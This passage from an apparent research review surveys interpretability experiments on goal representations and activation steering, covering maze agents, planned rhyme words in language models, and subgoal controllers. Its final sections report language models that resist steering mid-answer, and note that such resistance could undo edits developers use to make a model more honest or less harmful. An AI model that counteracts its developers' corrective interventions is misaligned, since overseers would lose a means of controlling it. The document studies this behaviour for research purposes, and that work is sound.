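If the level of activation identifies the target, raising or lowering it should change where the agent goes. The student tested this in the cross-shaped maze by adding the same number, the offset, to every activation in a layer. For each object, the table shows the highest share of trials in which the agent went for it at any offset tried.

| Layer | Object | Offset | Share of trials |
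|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | Blue key | 0 | 93% |
| conv4a | Green key | +4.8 | 94% |
| conv4a | Red key | −5.8 | 52% |
| conv4a | Gem | not given | 3% |
| conv2a | Red key | +0.30 | 75% |
| conv2a | Gem | +0.40 | 12% |
| conv1a | Gem | not given | 50% |

The agent still found its way around the maze, though it more often collected nothing when the offsets were extreme. Many other methods, including vectors like the ones Mini and colleagues used, gave far less precise control. The figures are the highest from a search over many offsets, so new trials at the same settings might score somewhat lower. The student also could not predict which offset would lead to which object.

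An offset is the same at every square, so it contains no information about where the green key is, and the agent still had to find the key from the picture. The edit therefore changed which object the agent pursued, whereas the edits in the cheese maze may only have misled the agent about where the cheese was.

The edit may have changed a different belief, though. During an ordinary level, the average activation in many channels jumps each time the agent collects something. In channel 18 of conv4a, it rose from −12.6 at the start of one level to −0.8 at the end. Adding 4.8 at the start would bring it to −7.8, about 40% of the way to the final value. The student proposes that a positive offset imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. On this account, the agent's order of preference stays the same, and the edit only misleads it about how far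 it has got.

The red key results are a problem for this explanation. A larger positive offset should imitate a still later stage and send the agent to the red key, but in conv4a a negative offset worked best for red. The student is unsure why and suggests the signal may somehow wrap around.

### Why early edits reach the later goals

In conv4a, success falls in the order the agent normally collects the objects: 94% for the green key, 52% for the red key and 3% for the gem. The student thinks the red key is hard to reach because it is always the last key in training, so the network has the strongest tendency against pursuing it first. By the same reasoning, the gem would be even harder to reach, because the agent normally collects it after the red key.

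Earlier layers follow this pattern less closely. An offset in conv2a sent the agent to the red key in 75% of trials, and one in conv1a, the first layer, sent it to the gem in 50%. The student suggests that the network has not yet combined its information about the objects into a choice of target at this point, so an early edit can bypass the learned order.

However, an early edit could also work by changing how the rest of the network identifies the objects. The objects differ in colour, and several channels in the first layer each detect a particular object. If an offset there made the gem resemble a blue key, the agent would go to the gem while still following the learned order. Reading the target from a later layer would help to decide between the two explanations. The edit would have bypassed the order if the target was represented as the gem, and disguised the gem if the target was represented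 as a blue key at the gem's location.

### Negative values in places still to visit

The student next looked at where in the grid the activations change. In channel 18, strongly negative values follow the corridors of the maze and mark areas where the agent still has to go. When the agent collects an object, the values around that object rise almost to zero. The student calls this spatial gating.

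To test it, the student held activations at zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze. The agent could still walk anywhere, but in every trial it went to the remaining arm. In one example, it abandoned the blue key and went to the green one. The agent still avoided the edited arms after the student shuffled the objects. The student then removed channels from the edit one by one and found that 13 of the 32 were enough to keep the agent out of those arms every time. Leaving out one of these 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

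The student describes the negative values both as marks on places worth visiting and as a way of suppressing targets whose turn has not come, somewhat like the inhibition between directions in the Sokoban network. The clamping test favours the first description. If negative values held the later targets back, setting those values to zero should have drawn the agent to the targets, but it kept away from them.

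But the result also has a simpler explanation. The same channels carry information about which object is where, so setting them to zero in an arm may hide the object in it. An agent that can detect only one object will go to that object, with or without a gate. This could be checked by setting activations to zero only in the corridor leading to the blue key and leaving those around the key alone. If the agent still stayed away, the corridor activations would be affecting its choice by some means other than hiding the key.

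The 100% success rate also measures something different from the offset results, because clamping closes three of the four options, much as Bush and colleagues' "never" edits closed off the short path in Sokoban. The result shows that an experimenter can keep this agent out of a place, which is easier than making it prefer one target while the others remain available.

### Choosing a target and choosing a direction

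Linear probes show roughly where in the network each decision forms. The student trained one set to predict the current target object and another to predict the direction the agent should move. The fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) come after the convolutional ones, and fc3 produces the final move.

| Probe accuracy | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
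| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The student concludes that the network identifies its goal in the convolutional layers and turns it into a direction in the fully connected ones. The target scores fit this conclusion well, but the direction scores fit it less well because conv3a already reaches 63.6%, only about four points below the peak in fc2.

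The lowest scores are probably unreliable. In conv1a, the probe for the whole layer did no better than chance, yet five individual channels identified blue keys with over 90% accuracy. The whole-layer probe's input includes those channels, so the probe was probably fitted poorly. In fc3, the direction score was at chance even though the layer's output determines the move.

A high probe score for the target may not show that the network represents a goal. In ordinary play, the current target depends entirely on which objects are left, so a probe could score 99.3% by detecting whether the blue key is still in the picture. The roughly 7% of unedited trials in which the agent did not go for the blue key could separate the two explanations. If the probe output "blue" in those trials, it would be tracking what is in the maze, whereas if it output the object the agent pursued, it would be tracking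 the goal.

### Edits outside the normal range

In another test, the student set one channel to a chosen value at a single location and recorded which object the agent went for. Different ranges of values in the same channel sent the agent to different objects, as the account of shared channels predicts. But most of the successful values were well above the channel's 99.9th percentile in ordinary play.

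An edit of this size can control behaviour through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Suppose a channel's activation, a, normally lies between 0 and 6, and a later unit adds max(0, a − 10) to the score for moving up. The unit then adds zero in all of the agent's ordinary decisions. If an experimenter sets a to 15, the unit adds 5 to the score and the agent goes up every time, but this doesn't show how the agent normally chooses to go up.

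The student acknowledges this problem and treats the successful values as evidence about the structure of the weights, not about how the network normally operates. The student also could not be certain that the offsets act through the network's usual selection process. They imitate a later stage of the game in some respects, but they shift every channel by the same amount, which ordinary play does not do.

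Clamping to zero is safer, because zero is a normal value for these activations, which approach it in regions the agent has finished with. The combination is still unusual, because in ordinary play three arms are never finished while all three keys are still in the picture.

### What the edits had to overcome

Without any edit, the agent's first target follows the learned order in about 93% of trials. An offset in conv4a can replace blue with green as the first target almost as reliably. The same method works much less reliably for the red key and hardly at all for the gem, so success with one alternative goal does not show that an experimenter could switch the agent to any other.

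This is not yet evidence that one representation has priority over another, because the student did not find a separate representation of the order that an edit could oppose. There may be none, since the weights could implement the rule "first item still in the maze" directly. In that case, the offsets' success depended on how much they disturbed the network's calculation of the target from the picture.

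A better test would put a target and a direction in conflict. An experimenter could shift the convolutional layers to favour the green key while writing the direction of the blue key into fc2. The agent would probably follow the direction, but mainly because so little of the network comes after fc2 to undo the edit, as with the next-action channels in Sokoban.

All of these results come from one small network in one game, and most come from just one of the 60 checkpoints, or copies of the network, that the student saved during training. The gating pattern also appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed during training, so the set of 13 channels may not work at those checkpoints.

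Retraining could change the agent's behavior as well as its channels. *MultiSTEVE-1s* compares similarly trained agents that follow instructions in Minecraft. They were about equally capable on familiar tasks, but in one unfamiliar setting one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Even agents separated by a single flipped bit came to behave almost as differently as agents with entirely different random starting points. The cross-shaped maze is also an unfamiliar setting, so a second Heist agent with the same training might have a weaker preference for blue, or go somewhere else in response to the same offset.

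## Planned words and next steps in language models, 2025 to 2026

Language models learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and this training does not obviously require them to choose later words in advance. Since 2025, several teams have searched these models for internal representations of a later word or action that influence what the model produces before it.

Each token in a language model has its own activations in every layer, so an experimenter editing them has to choose a token as well as a layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a model could store a plan at one token and use it while writing the rest. To change that plan, the experimenter has to edit the activations at that token, in a layer before the heads copy the information onward.

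### An end word chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

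To find out, they trained a second network to reproduce part of the model's computation using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". An important group of these features was active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the closing sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which later made those words more probable.

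When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed too, because "like a starving" leads to an animal, not a habit. The team also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" taken from another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the newline.

In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word 70% of the time. That figure may be slightly too high, because one of the listed successes ends in "hare", not "rabbit". In the published examples, the rest of the line usually suits the new ending, as in a couplet about rain that ended "And all the world is wet and green." The planned word fits the definition of a goal representation well, because it encodes how the line will end and the model adapts the rest of the line when that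 word is changed.

These edits also created a conflict between the injected word and the rhyme scheme, since "green" does not rhyme with "grab it". In most of the poems, the model used the injected word and did not complete the rhyme, even though the first line was still in its context. However, the model derives its candidate words from the rhyme sound, so the team's edit came later in the computation than the rhyme sound did. The team did not test opposing edits of matched strength. The result shows that the planned word has a strong influence, but not that it would always have priority over the rhyme.

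Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their features missed some plans or the model does not always plan.

Anthropic later repeated the experiment on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe activations in words and another to turn descriptions back into activations. The description of the activations at the newline of the carrot couplet mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them at the newline.

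This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings. Some lines were odd, and one ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The team suggests that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that the model may spread it over several tokens, or that the conversion back into activations was imperfect. As in Haiku, the new words overrode the rhyme, but this test covers only one couplet.

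### Which token and which layer

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, they recorded activations on 85 first lines. To steer from one rhyme to another, they took the difference between the two rhymes' average activations, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, usually in an early layer. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in the middle layers.

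Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar pattern by copying activations between couplets with different rhymes. They tested 14 models from three families. In many of them, probes could read the coming rhyme from the newline's activations, and more clearly in larger models. But copying those activations redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, copying the last word's activations worked well in early layers and lost its effect around layer 30, just as copying the newline's began to work. Copying the newline's activations worked best in layer 33, with a 63% success rate.

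The change around layer 30 happens because attention heads move the information from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui replaced the output of the five heads that attended most strongly to the last word, they redirected the rhyme 46% of the time. Replacing only the top three did almost nothing, so editing heads one at a time would have missed their combined effect.

Smaller models gave negative results. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested the method of suppressing one word and injecting another on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The method worked only at the end of the prompt, next to where the model would write the rhyme, and even there it was strong enough to change the text in only two of seven combinations of model and feature set. When Jacopin injected a word at the newline and let the model write the whole line, the edit was clearly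 strong enough to change behaviour, but the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same.

Jacopin chose features that directly promote a word, so these tests could have missed a plan stored in some other form. Jacopin also ran a test that did not depend on features, replacing all of the newline's activations, in every layer, with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. Jacopin treats this as limiting where the Haiku finding applies, not as refuting it.

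The table shows where edits worked. The percentages measure different things, so they do not rank the models.

| Model | Study | Token edited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lindsey and colleagues | Newline | 70% of lines end in the injected word |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Newline | About 50% success on one couplet |
| Gemma-3-27B | Ma and Rui | Newline, layer 33 | 63% of lines take the new rhyme |
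| Qwen3-32B | Ma and Rui | Last word of first line, best layer | 74% take the new rhyme |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Ma and Rui | Last word of first line, best layer | 86% take the new rhyme |
| Gemma 2 2B | Jacopin | Last token before the rhyme | Injected word reaches 48% probability |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Jacopin | Last token before the rhyme | Injected word reaches 85% probability |

Size alone does not explain the pattern, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B but does not use the newline in this way.

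### A plan, or a mistake about the first line?

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this kind is universal, even in models with a billion parameters, while Ma and Rui conclude that only one of their 14 models has a planning site at the newline. The two groups have largely consistent data but disagree about what an edit to the last word changes.

Any model that rhymes has to use the sound of the first line's last word. If an experimenter makes the activations for "pain" resemble those for words that rhyme with "sick", the edit may only change the model's representation of how the first line ended. A model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment would then also end on something like "trick". The cheese-tracking channels in the maze agent raised the same problem.

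The newline has no sound of its own, so a rhyme representation there is a better candidate for a plan. But the five heads in Gemma-3-27B may only be copying the first line's sound there. Replacing the newline's activations does not show whether the model has already picked a word. The evidence from Haiku is more specific on this point because the team found and edited features for individual words.

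If the words before the rhyme change to prepare for it, that is a better sign of planning. Maar and colleagues tested for this by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the models to complete the rest. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, they produced the new rhyme at close to the usual rate. In one example, a line that began "Soaring above" ended "where true joy will sing" without steering and "bathed in a golden light" with it.

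In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found much less preparation in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They weakened the features for the first line's rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. The researchers then kept the steering on but replaced the middle of the line with words the models had written for the old rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme just as often, so the words written under steering had done little to prepare for it.

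Replacing the middle of the line also tests priority, because the rhyme features favour one sound and the half-written line was written for another. The half-written line made almost no difference. When the researchers turned the steering off but kept the words written under it, the original rhyme returned nearly 60% of the time. In these models, the representation at the end of the first line has priority over the words that follow it, probably because most of those words fit either rhyme.

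Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning over shorter distances. For example, a feature for "night" sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer ordinary stories, the larger models more often produced whole phrases that led up to the chosen word.

### When a planned word competes with a habit

Short grammatical choices, such as "a" or "an", offer a clearer test of whether a planned word overrides a heuristic, and they require no intervention on the model. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" next. But "a" is far more common in English, so a model that chooses the more common article will get this wrong.

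Hanna and Ameisen found that the two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The smaller models sometimes represented the planned word but still produced the wrong form. In a similar task with numbers, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The team then edited the features for the planned word. Removing them made the models worse at writing "an" but barely affected "a". Multiplying them by five greatly improved performance where the models had wrongly written "a". So a planned word can override the habit, but only if its representation is strong enough. Of the language model experiments, this one comes closest to showing priority in the strict sense, though it involves planning only one word ahead.

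The planned word's effect on the article is mostly indirect. When the team strengthened the same features but held the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. The representation of "accountant" normally changes the output by activating features that promote "an". Maar and colleagues found that the planned word influenced the article in all 23 of their models. Steering at the question mark towards an answer that begins with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common.

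A model can also plan on some problems within a task and improvise on others. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, counted a feature as part of a plan only if it pointed to a later token and suppressing it removed that token and changed both the next token and something in between. On the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met this standard. On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised.

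In one problem, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Features for that "1" were already active several tokens before the model wrote it. When the team suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and left out the sorting rule. The planned "1" therefore influenced the choice of the earlier comma, but the team did not test it against a competing plan. They also excluded cases in which suppression produced nonsense, because nonsense doesn't show that a plan was removed.

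### A language model that navigates a grid

The models in the rhyme experiments wrote their answers straight away. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning first. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position, and chose one move at a time.

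The team trained probes on activations from just before and just after the written reasoning. One probe, a small neural network with a hidden layer, predicted the contents of each grid square. It was about 75% accurate before the reasoning and 60% accurate afterwards. A linear probe in a similar test reached only 39%. The decoded maps were blurred, but they usually placed the agent and the goal near their true locations.

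Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. Using activations from after the reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions, although the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider layout and longer plans to the immediate action.

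Random guessing, which would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, is too low a baseline for the 7.3% result because routes often continue in a straight line. Suppose a probe picks the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and always predicts that the agent will keep going the same way. If the agent does so with 65% probability at each step, the probe will get all five moves right 0.415 × 0.65⁴ = 7.4% of the time without reading any plan beyond the first move. The published results therefore show the next move becoming clearer more convincingly than they show a stored route.

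### Edits that changed nothing

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model used the information the probes decoded. They made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that every best move in one was wrong in the other. Copying activations from one run to the other at a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, whether they replaced activations at the tokens that described the grid or at the tokens the probes had read.

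Copying the activations from all layers at once did change the move, but only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. Neither result shows that the researchers steered a plan. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens has nearly the same effect as giving the model a different grid. Replacing them at the token just before the answer imposes a decision already made in another run, much like editing the next-action channels in Sokoban.

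The experiment shows that a probe can read information at a place where replacing the activations has no effect on the move. The failure of these single-layer edits does not prove that the model ignores its map, because the researchers tested only three layers, and later tokens can draw grid information from layers that the edit left unchanged. The nonlinear probe also does not provide a single direction to steer along.

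In a separate test, the team put a key in grids that had no door, so the key was useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of trials, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The assigned goal usually had priority over the key, which influenced the agent most when picking it up did not lengthen the route. Since the team did not edit any representation of the key, they could not tell where in the network this conflict arises.

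### When the plan is also in the text

A model that writes out its reasoning can store a plan in that text as well as in its hidden activations. Once it has written "the goal is to the right, so I should move right", it can use that sentence when generating every later token, and changing the hidden activations does not change the words already written.

This makes the plan difficult to edit both before and after the reasoning. If an experimenter changes the plan before the reasoning begins, the model can work out the route again from the grid in the prompt, and the edit matters only if it changes what the model writes. If the experimenter waits until the reasoning is finished, the edit conflicts with the conclusion the model has already written.

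If the model gives the written conclusion more weight than the hidden state, editing the hidden state won't change the move, just as changing the warehouse robot's route didn't turn it when its destination had more weight. A probe on the hidden state could still have predicted the move perfectly before the edit, because the hidden state and the text had always matched.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment on this kind of model in which researchers edited activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, then forced the model to answer. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole 12-token state with one from another run produced the other run's action in 20.8% of cases.

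The larger edit shows that these activations have some influence. Its limited success is consistent with a plan that also exists in earlier parts of the text, but the researchers had no steering direction known to work in this model, so the edits may have failed because they were in the wrong layers or directions. Even a successful edit may not last, since a model can return to its earlier answer as it continues writing.

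None of these experiments shows whether the text or the hidden state has priority. An experimenter could test this by rewriting the reasoning to favour left while copying activations that favour right into the tokens after it.

### Controllers that hold a subgoal for many actions

The strongest evidence that an internal edit can control a long series of actions comes from small sequence models rather than language models. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots that had to control each joint. The models never received labels for the location an agent was heading towards.

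Probes could nevertheless read the current subgoal from the grid model's activations. To test whether they could control it, the team trained a separate controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activation vector e at every step:

e' = e + Ue

Unlike a fixed steering vector, the controller makes a change that depends on the current activations. Suppose U turns (a, b) into (b, −a). If e is (2, 1), the controller adds (1, −2) and the result is (3, −1). If e is (1, 3), it adds (3, −1) and the result is (4, 2). The same controller can therefore stay active while the agent turns corners and avoids walls, and the rest of the network chooses the individual moves.

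By switching on the right controllers in the right order, the team got the models to complete sequences that were longer than those in training and had the subgoals in new orders. Control worked best near the middle layers, although probes could read the subgoal up to the last layer. In the team's view, the models need several layers to turn a subgoal into specific actions, so too few would remain after a late edit.

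The team then trained another network, the metacontroller, to choose controllers without being told the subgoals. It stores a code z for the current controller and updates it at each step:

new z = β × candidate + (1 − β) × old z

Here β is a number between 0 and 1. Real codes are vectors, but in an example with single numbers, if the old code is 2 and the candidate is 6, a β of 0.01 gives 2.04, so the controller hardly changes. A β of 0.99 gives 5.96, which is effectively a switch. After training, β stayed near 0 for long stretches and rose to nearly 1 when the agent's subgoal changed, even though nothing in the training directly rewarded rare switching.

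This allowed the model to learn new tasks by trying out subgoals instead of single actions. It earned a reward only for completing a whole sequence. When the trained model chose its actions one at a time, it succeeded about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. Subgoals help because they leave fewer choices to get right. If a task has one correct series of ten moves and four options at each step, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰). If the same task consists of three subgoals with four options each, random choices succeed once in 64 attempts (4³).

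Learning with subgoals reached a high success rate, while standard reinforcement learning on single actions did not succeed within a million episodes. A version that chose a new controller at every step began with a fairly high success rate but did not improve, so holding a subgoal over time was important for learning. These results compare two ways of exploring, so they don't show whether editing a subgoal has more effect than editing a next-action representation.

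The controllers overcame the model's tendency to repeat sequences from its training data, which shows that a subgoal edit can override a learned order while the edit is active. But the team trained the controllers to produce the desired behaviour, so they may add a new signal instead of changing the model's own subgoal representation.

Kobayashi and colleagues did not test a controller against an opposing edit to the next action. They could use a controller for the blue location while steering the last layers towards a move away from it. The late edit would probably determine that move, as late edits did in Sokoban. If the agent then found a new route to blue, the subgoal would still control the overall route.

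## Language models that resist steering, 2025 to 2026

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which returned to its own plan only after the experimenters stopped editing, some language models return to their task while the steering is still active. In the language model experiments, the steering vector pulls the model towards a subject unrelated to its prompt and so competes with the task.

### Starting over in mid-answer

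McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this behaviour endogenous steering resistance. They gave five models 38 simple requests, such as explaining how to organise a closet. They used sparse autoencoders to choose features unrelated to each request, then added one feature's vector to the model's activations at every token it generated. They adjusted the strength for each feature until the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

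A second language model scored the responses. It split a response into separate attempts only where the text explicitly started over, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". A response counted as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

In one example, the team steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while asking it how to calculate a probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation that scored 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, an irrelevant law from optics, which the team attributes to the continuing steering.

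Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and recovered in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts helped. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each recovered in less than 1% of responses. Size may explain the difference, but the team could not separate its effect from those of architecture and training. They also steered the largest model about 41% of the way through its layers and the others 48% to 62%, which left the largest model a larger share of its layers to counteract the steering.

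Explicit recovery is therefore rare even in the model that does it most. The 3.8% is a share of all responses, including some that had nothing to recover from, because first attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. If every first attempt scored either 0 or 90, the average of 26.3 would mean that 29% of responses never went off topic, and the recovery rate among the rest would still be only 5.4%. The method also misses cases where a model returns to the subject without saying so. The team tried to measure these recoveries with a different scoring prompt, but abandoned it because it gave much higher scores than a human rater did.

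The models never started over in 7,892 control responses without steering, which shows that the steering causes the restarts. A second control shows that the restarts do not depend on how the team made the vectors. Llama-3.3-70B still recovered in 3.6% of 278 responses when the team made the vectors from the titles of random Wikipedia articles instead of autoencoder features.

### What triggers a restart

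A model might start over because some part of it responds to the steering, or because the text so far is off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering and had the same model continue them unsteered. Without steering, the model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same requests. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

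Off-topic text alone can thus trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. The model often stays on topic after a restart even though the steering continues, which is better evidence of resistance than the restart itself.

The team tested whether the on-topic text the model had just written could explain the improvement. For 447 recoveries, they scored only the text after a given point. With steering and no opening text, continuations scored 8.7. When the model continued from an on-topic opening that the team had generated without steering, its continuations scored 30.4. The text the model had written after starting over scored 54.5. The on-topic opening therefore produced 21.8 of the 45.8 points of improvement, or about half.

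The other half may be partly a selection effect. An episode counted as a recovery only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, so the text that scored 54.5 came from attempts that had already succeeded. The continuations that scored 30.4 were new and had not been selected this way. A fairer comparison would restart the model from just after its correction phrase and score the new continuations.

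### Removing 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the restarts. They found 26 whose activity differed between answers paired with their own question and answers paired with a different question. Setting all 26 to zero under steering reduced the share of responses with more than one attempt by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. When random features with similar activity were set to zero instead, recoveries were 4.2%, so the effect is specific to the chosen features.

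Removing the 26 features still left three-quarters of the restarts, and the features do not look like a simple detector of off-topic text, because eight of them were more active when the text was on topic. On 20 new requests, removing only these eight seemed to reduce recoveries about as much as removing the other 18. But there were only about 12 recoveries in 239 responses before the removal and seven to nine after it, too few for a reliable comparison. The paper does not claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

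### A benefit and a risk for safety

The authors think recovery could help or harm safety. It might protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations, but it might also undo steering that developers use to make the model more honest or less harmful, because the model can't distinguish helpful edits from hostile ones. The experiments tested neither case, since the vectors only pulled towards irrelevant subjects. At a recovery rate of 3.8%, both effects would be small.

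Prompting could change how often models corrected themselves. When instructed to stop and get back on track after going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 31.7% of responses and recovered in 14.8%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction was less useful. It made the model start over more often but did not raise the share of restarts that improved the answer.

### Steering and context as shifts in the odds

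If one added sentence can nearly quadruple the recovery rate, the contest between task and steering may depend on how strong each is, with no fixed ranking of goals. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose an account of this kind. In their model, steering and context both shift the log odds of a behaviour, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability:

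log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial tendency, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The parameter a sets how much steering counts, γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less.

Suppose a behaviour starts with log odds of −2, a probability of 12%. Steering that adds 3 brings the log odds to 1 and the probability to 73%. If the prompt then contributes −3, the log odds return to −2 and the probability to 12%. The steering still adds 3 and nothing in the model has detected it, but the prompt cancels its effect.

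The effect of steering also depends on how likely the behaviour was to begin with. The same steering of +3 would raise a behaviour with log odds of −6 only from 0.2% to 4.7%. An experimenter who looked only at the text might conclude that the model was resisting, even though the vector had shifted the log odds by the same amount.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about personas, such as one that believes life has no meaning. They put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, steered the model towards or away from the persona, and measured the probability of the persona's answer. They fitted a, b, γ and α at some steering strengths and used the fitted values to predict the results at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas.

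The formula also predicts how many examples make the persona's answer more likely than not. With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the square root of N must reach 4, which takes 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 reduces this to 4 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36. The correlation between predicted and actual crossing points was 0.97.

The results are impressive for such a simple formula, but they come from narrow conditions. Every question had two possible answers, and the formula held only at moderate steering strengths. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The examples in the prompt always supported the persona, so the team tested opposition only by steering away from the persona. It did not test steering toward the persona when the examples contradicted it.

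Steering and context can have equal effects on the odds while doing different things inside the model. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under practical assumptions, almost no steered set of activations could be produced by any prompt.

The account is also consistent with recovery from steering, because off-topic text becomes part of the context and could make a phrase like "wait" more likely. But the formula counts examples that the experimenter supplies and has no term for text the model writes under steering, so it does not predict whether or when the model will restart.

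### The same vector on different inputs

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the same vector shifts the log odds by different amounts on different questions, whereas under the formula the shift would be constant. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-answer questions and measured how much each vector changed the log odds of one answer against the other, which is the difference between the two answers' scores. The average shift was in the intended direction, but for about a third of questions the vector made the desired answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

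The two findings are compatible because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages. If a vector shifts three questions by +4, +3 and −1, the average shift is +2, and a formula fitted to that average can predict it well but still be wrong about the third question.

Braun and colleagues attribute the failures to averaging the activation differences between answers with and without the behaviour, which can point in different directions from one question to the next. If two such differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average, (3, 0), works for both. If they are (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the average is (0.5, 1), which is at right angles to the second difference and would do nothing for inputs like that one. The vectors worked best on question sets where the differences pointed in similar directions. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a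 single fixed vector is too simple an edit for behaviours that the model does not represent along one direction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this to more models in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They divided the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the total variation within the groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the answers. In artificial data where they knew the true direction of the behaviour, a high ratio meant that the averaged vector was close to that direction. The evidence is correlational, so it does not prove that a better vector would have strengthened steering where it was weak.

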